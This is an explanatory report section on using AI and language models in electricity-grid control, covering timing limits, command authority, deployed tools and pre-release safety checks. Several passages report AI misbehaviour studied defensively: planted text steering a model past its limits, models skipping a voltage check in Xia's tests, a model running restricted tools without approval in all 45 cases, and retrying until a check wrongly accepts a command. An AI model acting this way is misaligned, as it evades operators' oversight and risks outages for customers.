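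Preset limits might let the system move at most 100 MW and do no switching. It moves the 100 MW, which lowers the flow on the line to 620 MW, and asks a person about the other 50 MW. If it confuses the two power stations, the same 100 MW raises the flow to 700 MW, so the limit restricts the size of a mistake without preventing it. The limit also has to apply to the total moved over a period of time, or the system could move 100 MW repeatedly. Separate software should enforce it, because text planted by an outsider could lead a language model to ignore a limit in its instructions.

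Engineers would already call acting within preset limits closed-loop operation, because software releases the command. The table uses "closed loop" for operation without the cap or the restriction on switching. The system moves all 150 MW, monitors the line, and opens the busbar breaker if a power station doesn't respond. An operator can intervene, but CAISO's experience in 2016 showed that a veto is of little use when the software acts before people can exercise it.

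### The jobs a language model is fast enough for

Jin and colleagues timed six language models from 2025 on a contingency analysis of the 118-location test network, with a solver doing the calculations. The models took 25 to 93 seconds.

| Job | Time available | Does a study of 25 to 93 seconds fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Tripping a faulty line | Milliseconds | No |
| AGC | At most 6 seconds between calculations | No |
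| Real-time dispatch | About 5 minutes | Yes, with at least 3 minutes left for checks |
| DERMS limits | 5 minutes between a device's requests, by default in Australia | Yes |
| Switching plans | Hours or days | Yes |

A language model can't replace a protection relay because a short circuit would damage equipment long before the model began to answer. It also can't replace automatic generation control (AGC), which would have to recalculate area control error (ACE) at least 15 times during the slowest of the six studies. A controller that responds to an error measured 90 seconds ago may raise generation just after demand has fallen, which worsens the imbalance.

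Consistency is also a problem. Five of the six models named the same five lines as most critical and found a worst overload of 137%. The sixth named a different set and reported 165%. An engineer has time to investigate such a difference when reviewing a switching plan, but not between a fault and a relay trip.

Most of the delay comes from the language model. In another test by Rojas and colleagues, an AI system took about 30 seconds to schedule a site's car chargers, while the solver alone took less than a second. A language model could therefore help an engineer propose AGC or relay settings days in advance, while ordinary software handles the fast work.

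Other kinds of AI can be much faster. A small neural network can produce an answer in milliseconds, so the objection to using one in a relay would be that it is hard to prove how it would behave in every fault. Demand for fast automation is growing because data centres can sharply change their power use within tens of milliseconds (PNNL, 2026), which is faster than a person or a current language model can react.

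The overloaded line leaves much more time. If the second power station can raise its output by 15 MW a minute, the 150 MW increase takes ten minutes, so the commands must go out within 20 minutes of the start of the overload. A 93-second study takes less than a tenth of that time.

The timings could be longer on a real grid. Jin and colleagues found no clear increase in solution time for a related task on networks of up to 300 locations. But in the repair test by Rojas and colleagues, the average number of tool calls rose from 13 on the smallest network to more than 42 on the largest, which had only 57 locations.

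### Acting on the grid without command rights

An AI system can also affect equipment by changing information that other programs or people act on. Load forecasts and line ratings, for example, affect equipment through dispatch, as the earlier city example showed. Electricity Forum's *Integrated AI Driven Data Solutions for Utility OT Control Architecture*, a trade article, argues that a model's statistical guesses help control a live grid once they enter load forecasting or switching logic.

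Edits to the network model can be harder to notice. Anderson and colleagues use a line property of 0.1019 to show why units matter. It could mean 0.1019 ohms or 0.1019 per unit, a fraction of a reference value. For a 115-kilovolt line and the common reference of 100 megavolt-amperes, the per-unit value equals

0.1019 × 115² / 100 ≈ 13.5 ohms

Suppose two identical lines of this kind share 100 MW equally. If an AI system enters 0.1019 ohms for one of them, the model will assign 99 MW to that line and 1 MW to the other. State estimation would probably expose the error, because live meters would show 50 MW on each line. A study of next week's switching has no live readings to check against, so the error could make a dangerous plan look safe or a safe one look dangerous.

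An alarm-filtering tool needs only to read alarms and write to a screen, but it affects what operators do by changing what they see. A control room can receive 1,000 alarms an hour, according to Kroposki, so a tool that picks out the 20 most important would help a great deal. If it hides an alarm about an overloaded line, the operator is in much the same position as FirstEnergy's staff in 2003.

People can relay a drafted switching order and operate the breaker themselves. In 2022, control centres still exchanged most switching orders by telephone, according to Anderson and colleagues, partly because the protocols linking the centres didn't support equipment tags and work clearances. If an AI system writes the wrong breaker number in an order, repeating the order back over the telephone won't catch the mistake.

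A list of accounts with command rights would leave out all these cases. To know what an AI system can do to the grid, a utility also has to trace who and what uses the system's output.

### Inside the control network or in a cloud

Liu and colleagues note that control networks routinely block outgoing traffic to cloud services. They therefore designed Grid-Orch so that its language model and simulator can run entirely on local computers. Open-weight models, which utilities can download and run themselves, make this possible. The Rockies laboratory's alarm tool also runs on-site (Choi, 2026, *Control Room of the Future*).

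A local model keeps working when the internet connection fails, and the utility decides when to update it. But the utility has to buy the hardware and usually can't run the strongest commercial models, which their developers offer only as online services. A local model may also be closer to the equipment, and if an outsider steers it, the resulting commands start inside the security perimeter.

A cloud model can be more capable, but it depends on an outside connection and requires the utility to send grid data to another company. The provider may also replace the model with a version that the utility hasn't tested on its own network.

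US specialists disagree about whether the CIP standards permit cloud-based control-room software. According to Kroposki's slides, the standards currently allow no cloud service, but Khuhro reports that PNNL's speaker pointed to demonstrated ways of building compliant control-room applications in the cloud. The answer probably depends largely on whether the cloud software only analyses copied data or also operates equipment. PNNL plans to test AI tools from Amazon Web Services in its own operations centre, using both local and cloud computing.

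An AI system's authority is limited more by which way data can flow than by where the system runs. With a one-way export, a cloud model can read measurements and recommend a remedy for the overloaded line, but it can't place a draft in the dispatcher's queue because it can't send messages back. The operator reads the advice on a separate screen and enters the commands. The model also can't request readings that the utility didn't export.

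Drafting and releasing commands both require two-way access. A modest model inside the control network with a two-way connection to SCADA can therefore do more damage than a far more capable cloud model that receives only a one-way copy of the grid data. The cloud model's advice can still be wrong, however, and an operator who trusts it can carry it out.

### Why DERMS is technically the easiest route

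To open a transmission breaker, an AI system needs a path into the control network, the right SCADA point and software that can complete select-before-operate before the time-out. Acting through a DERMS often requires much less. Its usual standards, including IEEE 2030.5, build on the same request-and-reply methods as websites, and developers already connect language models to thousands of web services. The DERMS may also run in a cloud outside the utility's control network. A program with a suitable credential could change the limit for a whole group of homes in one request.

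A DERMS also has fewer human steps to remove. A dispatcher normally selects and confirms a breaker command, whereas a DERMS already calculates and sends thousands of limits automatically. An AI system that takes over the calculation can use the closed loop already in place. The timing of DERMS commands suits a language model as well.

The effect can still be large. If the power station near the customers in the overload example were unavailable, 30,000 home batteries in the same area could supply the 150 MW at 5 kW each. Even if instructions took five minutes to reach the batteries, they could respond within the line's 30-minute limit. But a request that named the wrong group could discharge 30,000 batteries on the wrong side of the line and increase the overload.

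Choosing the right group is the difficult part, because the data about DERs is unusually scattered. Anderson and colleagues describe how a device's capacity and owner are typically in planning or asset records, its output is in the billing system, and its place on the feeder is in the distribution software or a geographical database. The transmission model that shows the overloaded line is in the EMS, in a format that often can't represent customers' devices. An AI system could therefore have permission to command the batteries long before it had reliable information about which of them would help.

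## What AI systems do in grid control today

The language models that have come closest to live grid operations read outage requests and alarms and advise the people who decide what to do. They don't use a DERMS, though it may be the easiest route for an AI system's commands. Other language models choose and carry out actions, but only on simulated networks. The software that commands live equipment without a person's approval is mostly conventional, though it sometimes uses a machine-learning forecast as an input.

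### Outage requests at the California ISO

Before a company takes a line or generator out of service for maintenance, it sends a request to its system operator, whose staff check it for errors and conflicts. CAISO checks these requests for its own grid and, as reliability coordinator, for much of the western United States. By Khuhro's account, companies in that wider region submit more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 new transmission outage requests a day. Analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing each day's outages.

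Khuhro's company, OATI, built CAISO a set of language-model agents called Genie to help review outage requests. One agent prepares a report overnight, after checking how each request affects the network model and the market, comparing it with past outages and searching its text for keywords. For example, if a utility's form lists one transformer but an attached note mentions that a nearby line will also be off, the agent could flag the mismatch for a reviewer. A second agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages as conditions change. OATI calls some further agents "autonomous" because an event can start them without a person's request, but they still only analyse, monitor and advise.

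According to Khuhro, Genie is in production and analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. That is less than a second per request, compared with about three and a half minutes of analysts' time if the 40 hours cover all 700 daily requests. Reviewers still have to read the report and make the decisions, so the difference between the two figures isn't the time saved. Khuhro doesn't say how many of the 40 hours Genie saves or how many faulty requests it misses.

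CAISO's own accounts are older and more cautious. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a pilot whose suggestions "will remain advisory". According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, CAISO's staff were testing four agents one at a time in mid-2025 and had not yet established how long a review took without them. CAISO's chief executive still called the project a pilot at the end of that year (Mainzer, 2025, *ISO 2025 Year in Review*). Gopinathan, a CAISO adviser, presented the later results at the 2026 conference panel that Khuhro describes. CAISO has therefore given some support to the claim of production use, but the public version of that claim comes from the vendor.

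Genie checks maintenance requests, so an OATI executive overstated its role in telling Latitude Media that it would make California the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI". Its mistakes could still affect the grid, because CAISO uses information from those requests in its market software and reliability studies. If Genie and the reviewer both miss a wrong end date, a study may model a line as in service when it is still out.

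### Alarm assistants and eGridGPT

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is developing a broader assistant called eGridGPT. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. An operator asks a question, and a language model suggests actions based on the question and live EMS data. A digital twin, a simulation that follows the state of the real network, then tests the suggestions. The system discards those that would cause serious disruption, and the operator chooses from the rest. eGridGPT cannot carry out a suggestion itself.

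The one experiment in the report was much narrower. Regional staff usually spend weeks matching equipment names in EMS models to the different names in planning models. A small language model matched them within a minute. The researchers used its matches to convert a planning model, then simulated an event on it. The flow on a major path and the frequency were nearly the same as with the EMS model. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't report how many matches were wrong, and some errors could have gone unnoticed in this test. For example, a mismatched transformer serving a small town might barely change the flow on a major path.

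Choi's slides from June 2026 show eGridGPT in SEA-IT, the alarm dashboard with the yes-or-no prompts, but name no utility that uses it. The obstacles they list include emergencies unlike anything the model was trained on, and a lack of training data because confidentiality agreements cover utilities' records.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit organisation that does research for utilities, has a similar tool called aLLarMa. *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (EPRI, 2026) shows that an operator can ask in plain English for the voltage alarms at a substation, or for "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly. The tool returns a diagram, a table and a written explanation. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says its safeguards "eliminate hallucinations", but gives no error rate. The separation could keep invented alarms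 out of the table, but the language model still writes the explanation, which could be wrong.

In 2026 EPRI added basic suggested actions to aLLarMa. Anyone can try the tool on a public demonstration site, but there is no report in the slides of any control room using it.

EPRI's other assistant, Raphson, runs studies for engineers. One of its agents, still experimental, is designed to simulate short circuits, check that relays would trip in the right order, and update their settings. An engineer approves the scope of the work and reviews the results. The work happens offline, but if a wrong setting passed review and somebody loaded it into a relay, the relay could trip because of it, perhaps years later, much as one did near Niagara Falls in 1965. The trip could happen within milliseconds, faster than any operator could act.

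PNNL's work with Amazon Web Services is at an earlier stage. PNNL (2026) announced it in July and has not yet reported results. The tests will take place in an operations centre, which is a simulated control room according to an earlier release from PNNL (2026). The tools use neuro-symbolic AI, which combines a learned model's ability to recognise patterns with explicit knowledge, in this case of grid physics. They could help operators decide which lines to shut off during a wildfire, for example, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, a repost of the announcement.

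The partnership supports the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme. It also funds other AI tools for managing grid operations and supporting operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

### Language models that act on simulated grids

GridMind, the Argonne prototype, uses one language-model agent for economic dispatch with network limits and another for contingency analysis. An engineer can raise the demand at one location, ask for the cheapest safe generator outputs, and then ask which failure would do the most damage. The agents work only on standard test networks. Because the agents are built to run studies, GridMind's tests give little evidence of how often a language model can repair a grid in trouble. Better evidence comes from the repair test by Rojas and colleagues, whose system fully repaired fewer than half of its scenarios.

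Grid-Agent, a research prototype from 2025, also carries out its repairs in the simulator. A planning agent proposes a sequence of actions, such as operating switches, using batteries or disconnecting load. A second agent tries the sequence on a sandboxed copy of the network and checks the result with a power-flow calculation. If the plan makes matters worse, the system restores the saved state and tries again. The experiments used standard test networks, including one with 30 locations and one with 69.

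Suppose a line is carrying 110% of its limit. Closing a tie switch reduces this to 95%, but raises the flow on another line from 80% to 105% of its limit. Grid-Agent can restore the saved network, with the switch open, and try discharging a battery instead, having used only computing time on the failed attempt.

A real grid has no saved state to restore, so reversing an action means sending another command, which can fail or cause further trouble. An operator could reopen the tie switch, but by then the second line would have been overloaded for a while, and its relay might have tripped. If the plan had disconnected a hospital, restoring supply wouldn't undo the interruption. A sandbox is therefore most useful before the system sends any commands.

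Like contingency analysis, the sandbox misses an overload if its model has the wrong line limit. Published tests on standard networks can't reveal this kind of error because they have no real grid to compare the model with.

### Learned controllers and ordinary optimization

AGC, FLISR and volt-VAR optimization can run in a closed loop without AI, though vendors sometimes sell this kind of software as AI. The more important distinction is whether engineers wrote the rule that chooses the command or a program learned it from examples.

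Reinforcement learning is one way to learn such a rule. The program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for each result, and adjusts itself to earn higher scores. For voltage control, the score might be

score = −(losses in MW) − w × (number of voltages outside their limits)

Here w is the penalty for each violation. Suppose one action results in losses of 10 MW and keeps every voltage within limits, while another cuts losses to 7 MW but pushes one voltage too high. With w = 2, the first scores −10 and the second −9, so the program learns to prefer the violation. With w = 100, the second scores −107, so the program learns to avoid it. A conventional optimizer would typically treat the voltage limit as a fixed constraint and reject the second action however much it reduced losses.

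A learned controller is fast because most of the computing takes place during training, but a high average score doesn't guarantee a safe action in a situation the training didn't cover.

In 2019, researchers working with China's State Grid installed a prototype of this kind in the control centre of its Jiangsu provincial company. It exchanged data with the EMS every five minutes and calculated actions to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. Its developers tested it numerically on snapshots of the operating grid, which is stronger evidence than a test on a standard 30-location network. But the tests don't establish that the program moved equipment without an operator's approval.

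Learned and conventional methods can be hard to tell apart in software for low-voltage networks. Suppose a German network operator's transformer can carry 400 kW and is carrying 430, with ten car chargers drawing 11 kW each. The software can remove the 30 kW overload with a simple calculation that limits each charger to 8 kW, which is above the 4.2 kW minimum. A learned model could help earlier in the process by estimating the load on streets without meters. If it estimated 390 kW instead of the true 430, the software would send no limit, even though every later step was conventional and correct.

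EPRI is testing whether learned models can speed up another conventional calculation, the choice of which power stations to run. Its competition, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026, scored entries for accuracy on realistic scenarios based on the Irish power system. Existing programs take so long that planners simplify their studies. A fast model that was usually right would let them examine many more cases, but an operator using it for tomorrow's schedule would still need to check that the chosen stations could meet demand.

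### Home batteries, vehicles and buildings

Commercial platforms already control customers' devices in a closed loop. The British supplier Octopus Energy schedules car charging through its Kraken platform, and Tesla dispatches home batteries as virtual power plants. No control room operator approves individual charging sessions or battery discharges. These systems have far more direct authority over equipment than the assistants in control rooms, although each device they control is small.

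Much of the work is again ordinary optimization. Suppose a car needs 14 kWh by seven in the morning and its charger supplies 7 kW. Electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour in the early evening, 10 cents from two to three in the morning and 12 cents from three to four. An optimizer schedules charging from two to four, which costs $1.54 instead of the $4.20 it would cost in the early evening. A learned model may forecast when the owner will leave, and the optimizer uses that forecast as its deadline. If the forecast is seven but the owner leaves at half past two, the car has received only a quarter of the energy it needed, even though the schedule was correct for the forecast deadline.

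Simultaneous responses are a risk here, as they are with export limits. If 10,000 such cars respond to the same prices, 70 MW of demand starts at two o'clock. A platform can reduce the jump by staggering start times, which doesn't require AI.

Published estimates of the benefits of automatic load control also often come from models. RAND, a US research organisation, describes a study that simulated a very cold week in Europe. In the simulation, software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Software that moved consumption to cheaper hours improved reserves and smoothed demand but had little effect on prices. Automatic control of wind turbines produced almost no savings.

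### RAND's simulation of many operators with AI

Even if one company's AI works well, a grid full of such systems may not. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, explores this with a model in which generators choose how much power to produce and load aggregators choose how much to consume. Each tries to improve its own result, and all incur a penalty when production and consumption don't match. They take turns, and in each turn some may lose their communication link and have to keep their previous choice.

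An operator doesn't always pick the best action. It chooses action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp[T·u(a)] / Σ exp[T·u(a′)]

Here u(a) is the action's value to the operator, the sum covers every action the operator considers, and a higher T makes the best action more likely to be chosen. In the experiment that produced the main result, operators with AI considered every possible action, while those without AI considered only small changes from their current output or load.

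Giving an operator more actions to choose from adds ways to make a large mistake. Suppose T = 1 and an operator has three nearby actions worth 0, −1 and −1. If AI adds ten drastic actions worth −4 each, each one is unlikely, but the operator has about a 9.5% chance of choosing one of them. Over 20 similar turns, the chance of choosing at least one drastic action is about 87%.

Tapia and colleagues gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each kind and ran the model 50 times for each case, with 1,000 turns per run. They scored the welfare of the whole system, and the best scores were close to zero. With three AI operators of each kind, the score rose quickly and stayed fairly stable. With six or more of each, a growing number of runs fell towards a much worse state, which scored about −4.5 million in the baseline model. One operator's drastic move could be too large for the next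 to correct, especially if the next also made a mistake. Operators without AI acted as a buffer because their mistakes were small.

When the researchers restricted the AI operators to small changes as well, the runs no longer collapsed in this way. They settled at about −970,000, well below the average of roughly −15,000 with only a few unrestricted AI operators. The restriction prevented the worst outcome but also reduced the benefit. Tapia and colleagues suggest that somewhat wider limits might do better.

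They also tested faster decisions, more reliable communication and a stronger tendency to choose the best action, but none of these caused the slip. Because they varied the capabilities one at a time, the main result doesn't cover an AI system with both more options and better judgement, which is presumably what a utility would want to buy. In the simulation, "AI" means a larger set of options with the same random choice as before, and there is no learned model.

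The game also leaves out much of a real grid, including overloaded lines, cascading failures and a central operator to correct imbalances, whereas a real balancing authority runs AGC continuously. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on, and they published the paper to invite informal review. RAND's popular summary calls the model "a working power grid", which is misleading. The result is a reason to cap the size of an AI system's actions and to test several systems together, but a utility can't use it to determine how many systems would be too many.

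### Who supplies the evidence

| System | What it does | Status | Main source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie at CAISO | Reviews outage requests and advises staff | In production, according to OATI; CAISO's 2025 accounts describe a pilot | Vendor and user |
| eGridGPT and SEA-IT | Suggests actions and sorts alarms | Prototype | Developer |
| aLLarMa | Answers questions about alarms and suggests basic actions | Public demonstration | Developer |
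| PNNL's tools with Amazon Web Services | Will advise operators | Tests planned in a simulated control room | Developer |
| GridMind | Runs studies on test networks | Simulated only | Developer |
| Grid-Agent | Carries out repairs on test networks | Simulated only | Developer |
| Jiangsu voltage controller | Calculates voltage-control actions | Prototype installed in a control centre in 2019 | Developer |
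| Home battery and vehicle platforms | Command customers' devices in a closed loop | In production | Operating companies |

This evidence comes mainly from organisations that built, sell or use the systems. It may still be accurate, and developers are often the only ones with access to the data. But these organisations choose which results to publish, and their figures tend to cover speed more than errors. The eight minutes for CAISO's requests and the one minute for eGridGPT's name matching, for example, both measure speed. An independent test would also measure how many faulty requests or wrong matches got through.

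New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned that their "growing dependency" poses a risk, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system.

None of these systems is documented as using a language model to release commands on a live grid. Genie, the one closest to daily operations, leaves every decision to a reviewer, and Grid-Agent acts only in a simulator. The home-device platforms release commands, but that doesn't show that a language model chooses them. An undisclosed case is possible, particularly at a private company that controls customers' devices through its own cloud and has little reason to publish how its software makes decisions.

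## Checking an AI system's command before it is carried out

Before a utility lets a language model operate live equipment, it needs a way to stop commands that are permitted but wrong. Access control verifies only the sender, and interlocks check conditions at only one substation. A release check calculates what a proposed command would do to the network and blocks the command if it would break a limit. Engineers already study planned switching in advance, but a release check repeats the study just before each command is sent. Many designs also require a person to approve the command, and specialists disagree about how much protection that adds.

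### From proposal to release

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a release check built for language models. It works in five steps:

1. The AI system picks from a closed list of command types. The prototype has four: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the load at one location, or do nothing. Each type has fixed fields, and the program rejects a command that doesn't fit them.
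2. The program takes a read-only copy of the current grid state, including the lines in service, the load and generation at each location, and the equipment limits.
3. It applies the command to the copy and runs a power-flow calculation.
4. It tests the result. The network must stay in one piece, lines and generators must stay within their limits, and the customers disconnected must not exceed a set budget, with a separate budget for critical loads.
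5. If the result passes every test, the program releases the command. Otherwise it sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits that the command would have broken, and refers the decision to a person or a separately certified controller.

The AI system has no credentials for the equipment, so it can't bypass the check. The program also logs every decision in a chain, so changing an old entry makes all the later ones inconsistent.

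When a check refuses a command, an AI system can use the reasons for the refusal to propose a better one. Rojas and colleagues allow a fixed number of retries before their design reports failure. Without a limit, an AI system could keep trying variations until it found one that the check wrongly accepted.

### The DC power flow and the release rule

TwinGridShield uses the DC power flow, a fast approximation that engineers apply to ordinary alternating-current grids despite its name. For a line between locations i and j, it gives

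fᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here fᵢⱼ is the flow in megawatts, θᵢ and θⱼ are the phase angles of the voltages at the two ends, and bᵢⱼ measures how much power the line carries per radian of difference. At every location, generation minus load must equal the total flow leaving on the lines. For the whole network, these equations become

p = AᵀBAθ and f = BAθ

where p lists generation minus load at each location, A records which locations each line joins, and B holds the lines' b values. The program solves the first equation for the angles and uses them in the second to find the flows. The approximation assumes that all voltages are normal, the angle differences are small and the lines lose no power.

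The release rule is then

release a only if a is well formed and M(x, a) ∈ S

where x is the current state, a is the command, M(x, a) is the state the model predicts, and S is the set of states that meet every limit.

Suppose two identical parallel lines carry 70 MW each and the power has no other path. If b is 1,400 MW per radian for each line, the angle difference between their ends is 0.05 radians. Opening one line doubles the difference to 0.1 radians and puts 140 MW on the other. If that line's true rating is 120 MW, the command is unsafe, and a check that uses this rating will block it. If the model instead has a rating of 150 MW, perhaps because nobody changed a winter value for summer, the command passes the check even though the flow calculation is correct, and the line is overloaded by 17%.

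### TwinGridShield's tests

Rafy tested the program on the IEEE 14-bus network, a standard test case with 14 locations, five generators and 20 branches. Each of the 1,000 trials used slightly different loads and one proposed command. The commands came from an artificial source instead of a language model. In the 500 trials that represented an attack, Rafy set the source to choose an unsafe command with 84% probability, and it chose one in 421 trials. That number therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker could mislead a real language model.

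| Check | Unsafe commands released, out of 421 |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format check | 421 |
| Text filter | 210 |
| TwinGridShield's physical check | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because all the unsafe commands were correctly formed. The text filter blocked a command only if the text behind it contained certain suspicious wording. The 500 ordinary trials also included 40 unsafe commands meant to represent honest mistakes, and the filter released all of them. The physical check blocked these 40 as well and refused no safe commands.

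The check's score of zero doesn't measure safety on a real grid, because Rafy used the same network model, grid state and limits to decide which commands were unsafe and to run the check. If every rating in the model had been twice its true value, the check would still have scored zero, because the same error would have affected both steps. As Rafy acknowledges, the result shows only that the program follows its own rule, which is worth testing because software often doesn't.

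A harder test ran the check on one set of values and scored its results against another. The table shows the share of truly unsafe commands that passed the check.

| Size of the error | Actual loads differ from the measured ones by up to this much | True line ratings are this far below the model's |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong ratings did more harm than wrong loads because the rating errors were all in the same direction, while the load errors partly cancelled out. The line with a true rating of 120 MW and a modelled rating of 150 MW is an example of the 20% case. A rating error is clearly dangerous, though the exact percentages depend on the test network, for which Rafy had to invent the line ratings.

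A utility could add a safety margin, for example by allowing only 80% of each modelled rating. A line modelled at 150 MW would then be limited to 120 MW, and the check would reject the 140 MW flow. It would also reject 125 MW on a line that really could carry 150 MW, which might block a useful remedy.

### Giving the check its own measurements

If a wrong measurement distorts the state estimate and leads an AI system to propose an unsafe command, a check that uses the same estimate will probably approve it. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured this on a simulated feeder with 123 locations and 26 solar plants. The 1,654 test cases were requests to let plants export more power, all deliberately close to the voltage limit. A conventional check that included bad-data detection approved 3% of the unsafe requests when the data was unfalsified and 95% when the solar readings were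 carefully falsified.

Xia's remedy takes readings from up to four customer meters, over a channel the attacker doesn't control, and adds the predicted voltage rise to each. If the limit is 126 volts, the false estimate is 123 and the request would add 2, the conventional check predicts 125 volts and approves. But if a meter reads 125, Xia's check predicts 127 and refuses. This method, followed by a small trial step, cut approvals of unsafe requests to 3.1%. It also refused 22% of the safe ones, although it would refuse far fewer in ordinary operation, when voltages are further from the limit. A simple 1% margin approved 22% of the unsafe requests and refused every safe one.

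How the check uses the meter readings also affects how many unsafe requests get through. The direct comparison let 8% through, but at a similar setting about 32% got through when Xia fed the same readings into the state estimator, which blended them with the false data. An early version of the independent check still used suspect data in one part of its prediction, and attacks aimed at this weakness got 87% of unsafe requests through. After Xia fixed the weakness, the best attack found got 20% through.

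Unintentional errors in the records were harder to guard against. When the records listed a solar plant on the wrong one of the feeder's three phases, the conventional check approved 42% of unsafe requests. The meters and the trial step together reduced this to 12%. In the trial step, the utility carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the voltage change with the predicted change before allowing the rest. Reading the meters takes minutes, so the method suits export limits better than emergencies.

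The check should run outside the language model, because text the model reads can lead it to skip the check, as happened twice in Xia's tests of Claude models. Enforcing the check on the decisions of three models removed seven voltage violations in total and added none. However, when Xia gave two models the check as an optional tool, they used it in at least 93% of runs, and making it compulsory brought no measurable improvement. Nearly all the remaining violations came from requests that had passed the check.

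### What a single-step check misses

TwinGridShield tests one command against one copy of the grid. Even with perfect data, several kinds of danger fall outside that test.

The DC power flow can't detect a voltage problem because it assumes that every voltage is normal. It would probably have shown no problem with connecting the extra lines in Spain in April 2025. A full AC power flow calculates voltage and reactive power but takes longer.

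Both calculations give the flows after the grid settles, but they don't cover the dynamics before then. While the grid is settling, generators can swing against each other, and some may trip before it reaches the predicted state.

The check can also fail when its model of the grid's topology is out of date. If a crew has opened one of two parallel lines by hand and the model still shows it in service, the check may approve opening the other, which would cut the supply. In Xia's tests, bad-data detection caught this kind of error and prevented any unsafe approvals. But the check then refused every safe request too, and would have kept doing so until somebody corrected the records.

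TwinGridShield also doesn't test the N-1 rule, so it can approve a command that leaves customers dependent on a single line. A stricter check would run contingency analysis on the predicted state.

Finally, commands that are safe one at a time can be dangerous together. Suppose three lines carry 60 MW each and are rated at 100 MW. Opening one raises the other two to 90 MW each, which is safe. But if commands to open two different lines arrive seconds apart and the check tests both against the same copy of the grid, it releases both and leaves 180 MW on the last line. The check therefore has to process commands in order and account for those already released, even if new measurements don't show their effects yet. For the same reason, limits on customer disconnections have to apply to a running total, since five commands that each disconnect 10% of the remaining load disconnect 41% altogether.

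### An assistant with four fixed rules

TwinGridShield tests what a command would do to the grid. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, instead control what a language model may do without permission. Their control-room assistant works with a simulation of the Greek transmission network and stored measurements. The language model chooses a tool and fills in its inputs, and a separate layer of ordinary software enforces four rules:

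- Only the nine tools on an approved list can run.
- Each request has a limited number of steps, five by default.
- A tool with side effects needs the operator's approval.
- The layer itself inserts the numbers in an answer, taking them from the simulation or the database.

The tools with side effects are a simulation of a line failure and two programs that start forecasts. None of them sends a command to the grid. The approval mechanism could work the same way for a breaker command, but the researchers haven't tested that.

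The 118 test tasks included ordinary questions, badly formed requests, missing data, failed services and attacks. The main language model completed 93.7% of its tasks in 590 runs. All four rules held in every one of those runs, and also in 1,416 runs across four models. Without the layer, the main model ran restricted tools without approval in all 45 cases that required approval, and the data fully supported the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers. The layer added at most 16 milliseconds to a request.

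Correctly written rules should produce a perfect score, as with TwinGridShield. The comparison without the layer is more informative, because it shows that the language model didn't reliably follow such rules by itself.

The operator still has to judge whether the assistant did the right thing. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, it chose the wrong tool or inputs, for example by retrieving the generation forecast instead of the load forecast or simulating the wrong hour. The numbers it returned were genuine, but they weren't what the user had asked for. In three other runs, the user asked for a simulation of two line failures and the assistant proposed only one. The layer correctly held the proposal for approval, but a person would have had to notice that a line was missing. The tests can't show how often an operator would notice, because a program played the operator and approved the proposals automatically.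 Mylonas and colleagues plan a study with people.

### How reliable is a person's approval?

The transmission operator TenneT already uses an AI tool called GridOptions in its control room, according to *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*. The tool proposes plans to relieve overloaded lines within the next 24 hours. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) explains that operators keep full control of the decision.

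The main worry about relying on approval is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as trusting automated output too much and discounting information that contradicts it. In an experiment described in the report, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Checking a grid command likewise takes far more effort than approving it.

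In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and later with AI. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger, but it didn't make them abandon correct answers more often. Earlier research is mixed, and some studies found that people rely less on automation when they are in a hurry.

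In software development, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a session in which it had replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% stopped it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands.

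These results favour a feature that Anthropic sells. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a dispatcher whose mistake could black out a town. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports caution about the results. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four didn't, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic versions of their own work.

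People can also mistakenly reject correct AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and the general public did this more often than they accepted wrong advice. An operator who rejected a good remedy might leave a line overloaded.

There is very little evidence about grid operators themselves, and nobody can yet say what share of an AI system's mistakes a trained dispatcher would catch. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) tested a tool that suggests responses to possible failures, and measured the user's trust, workload and performance. The methods were thorough, but the published results come from a single pilot participant.

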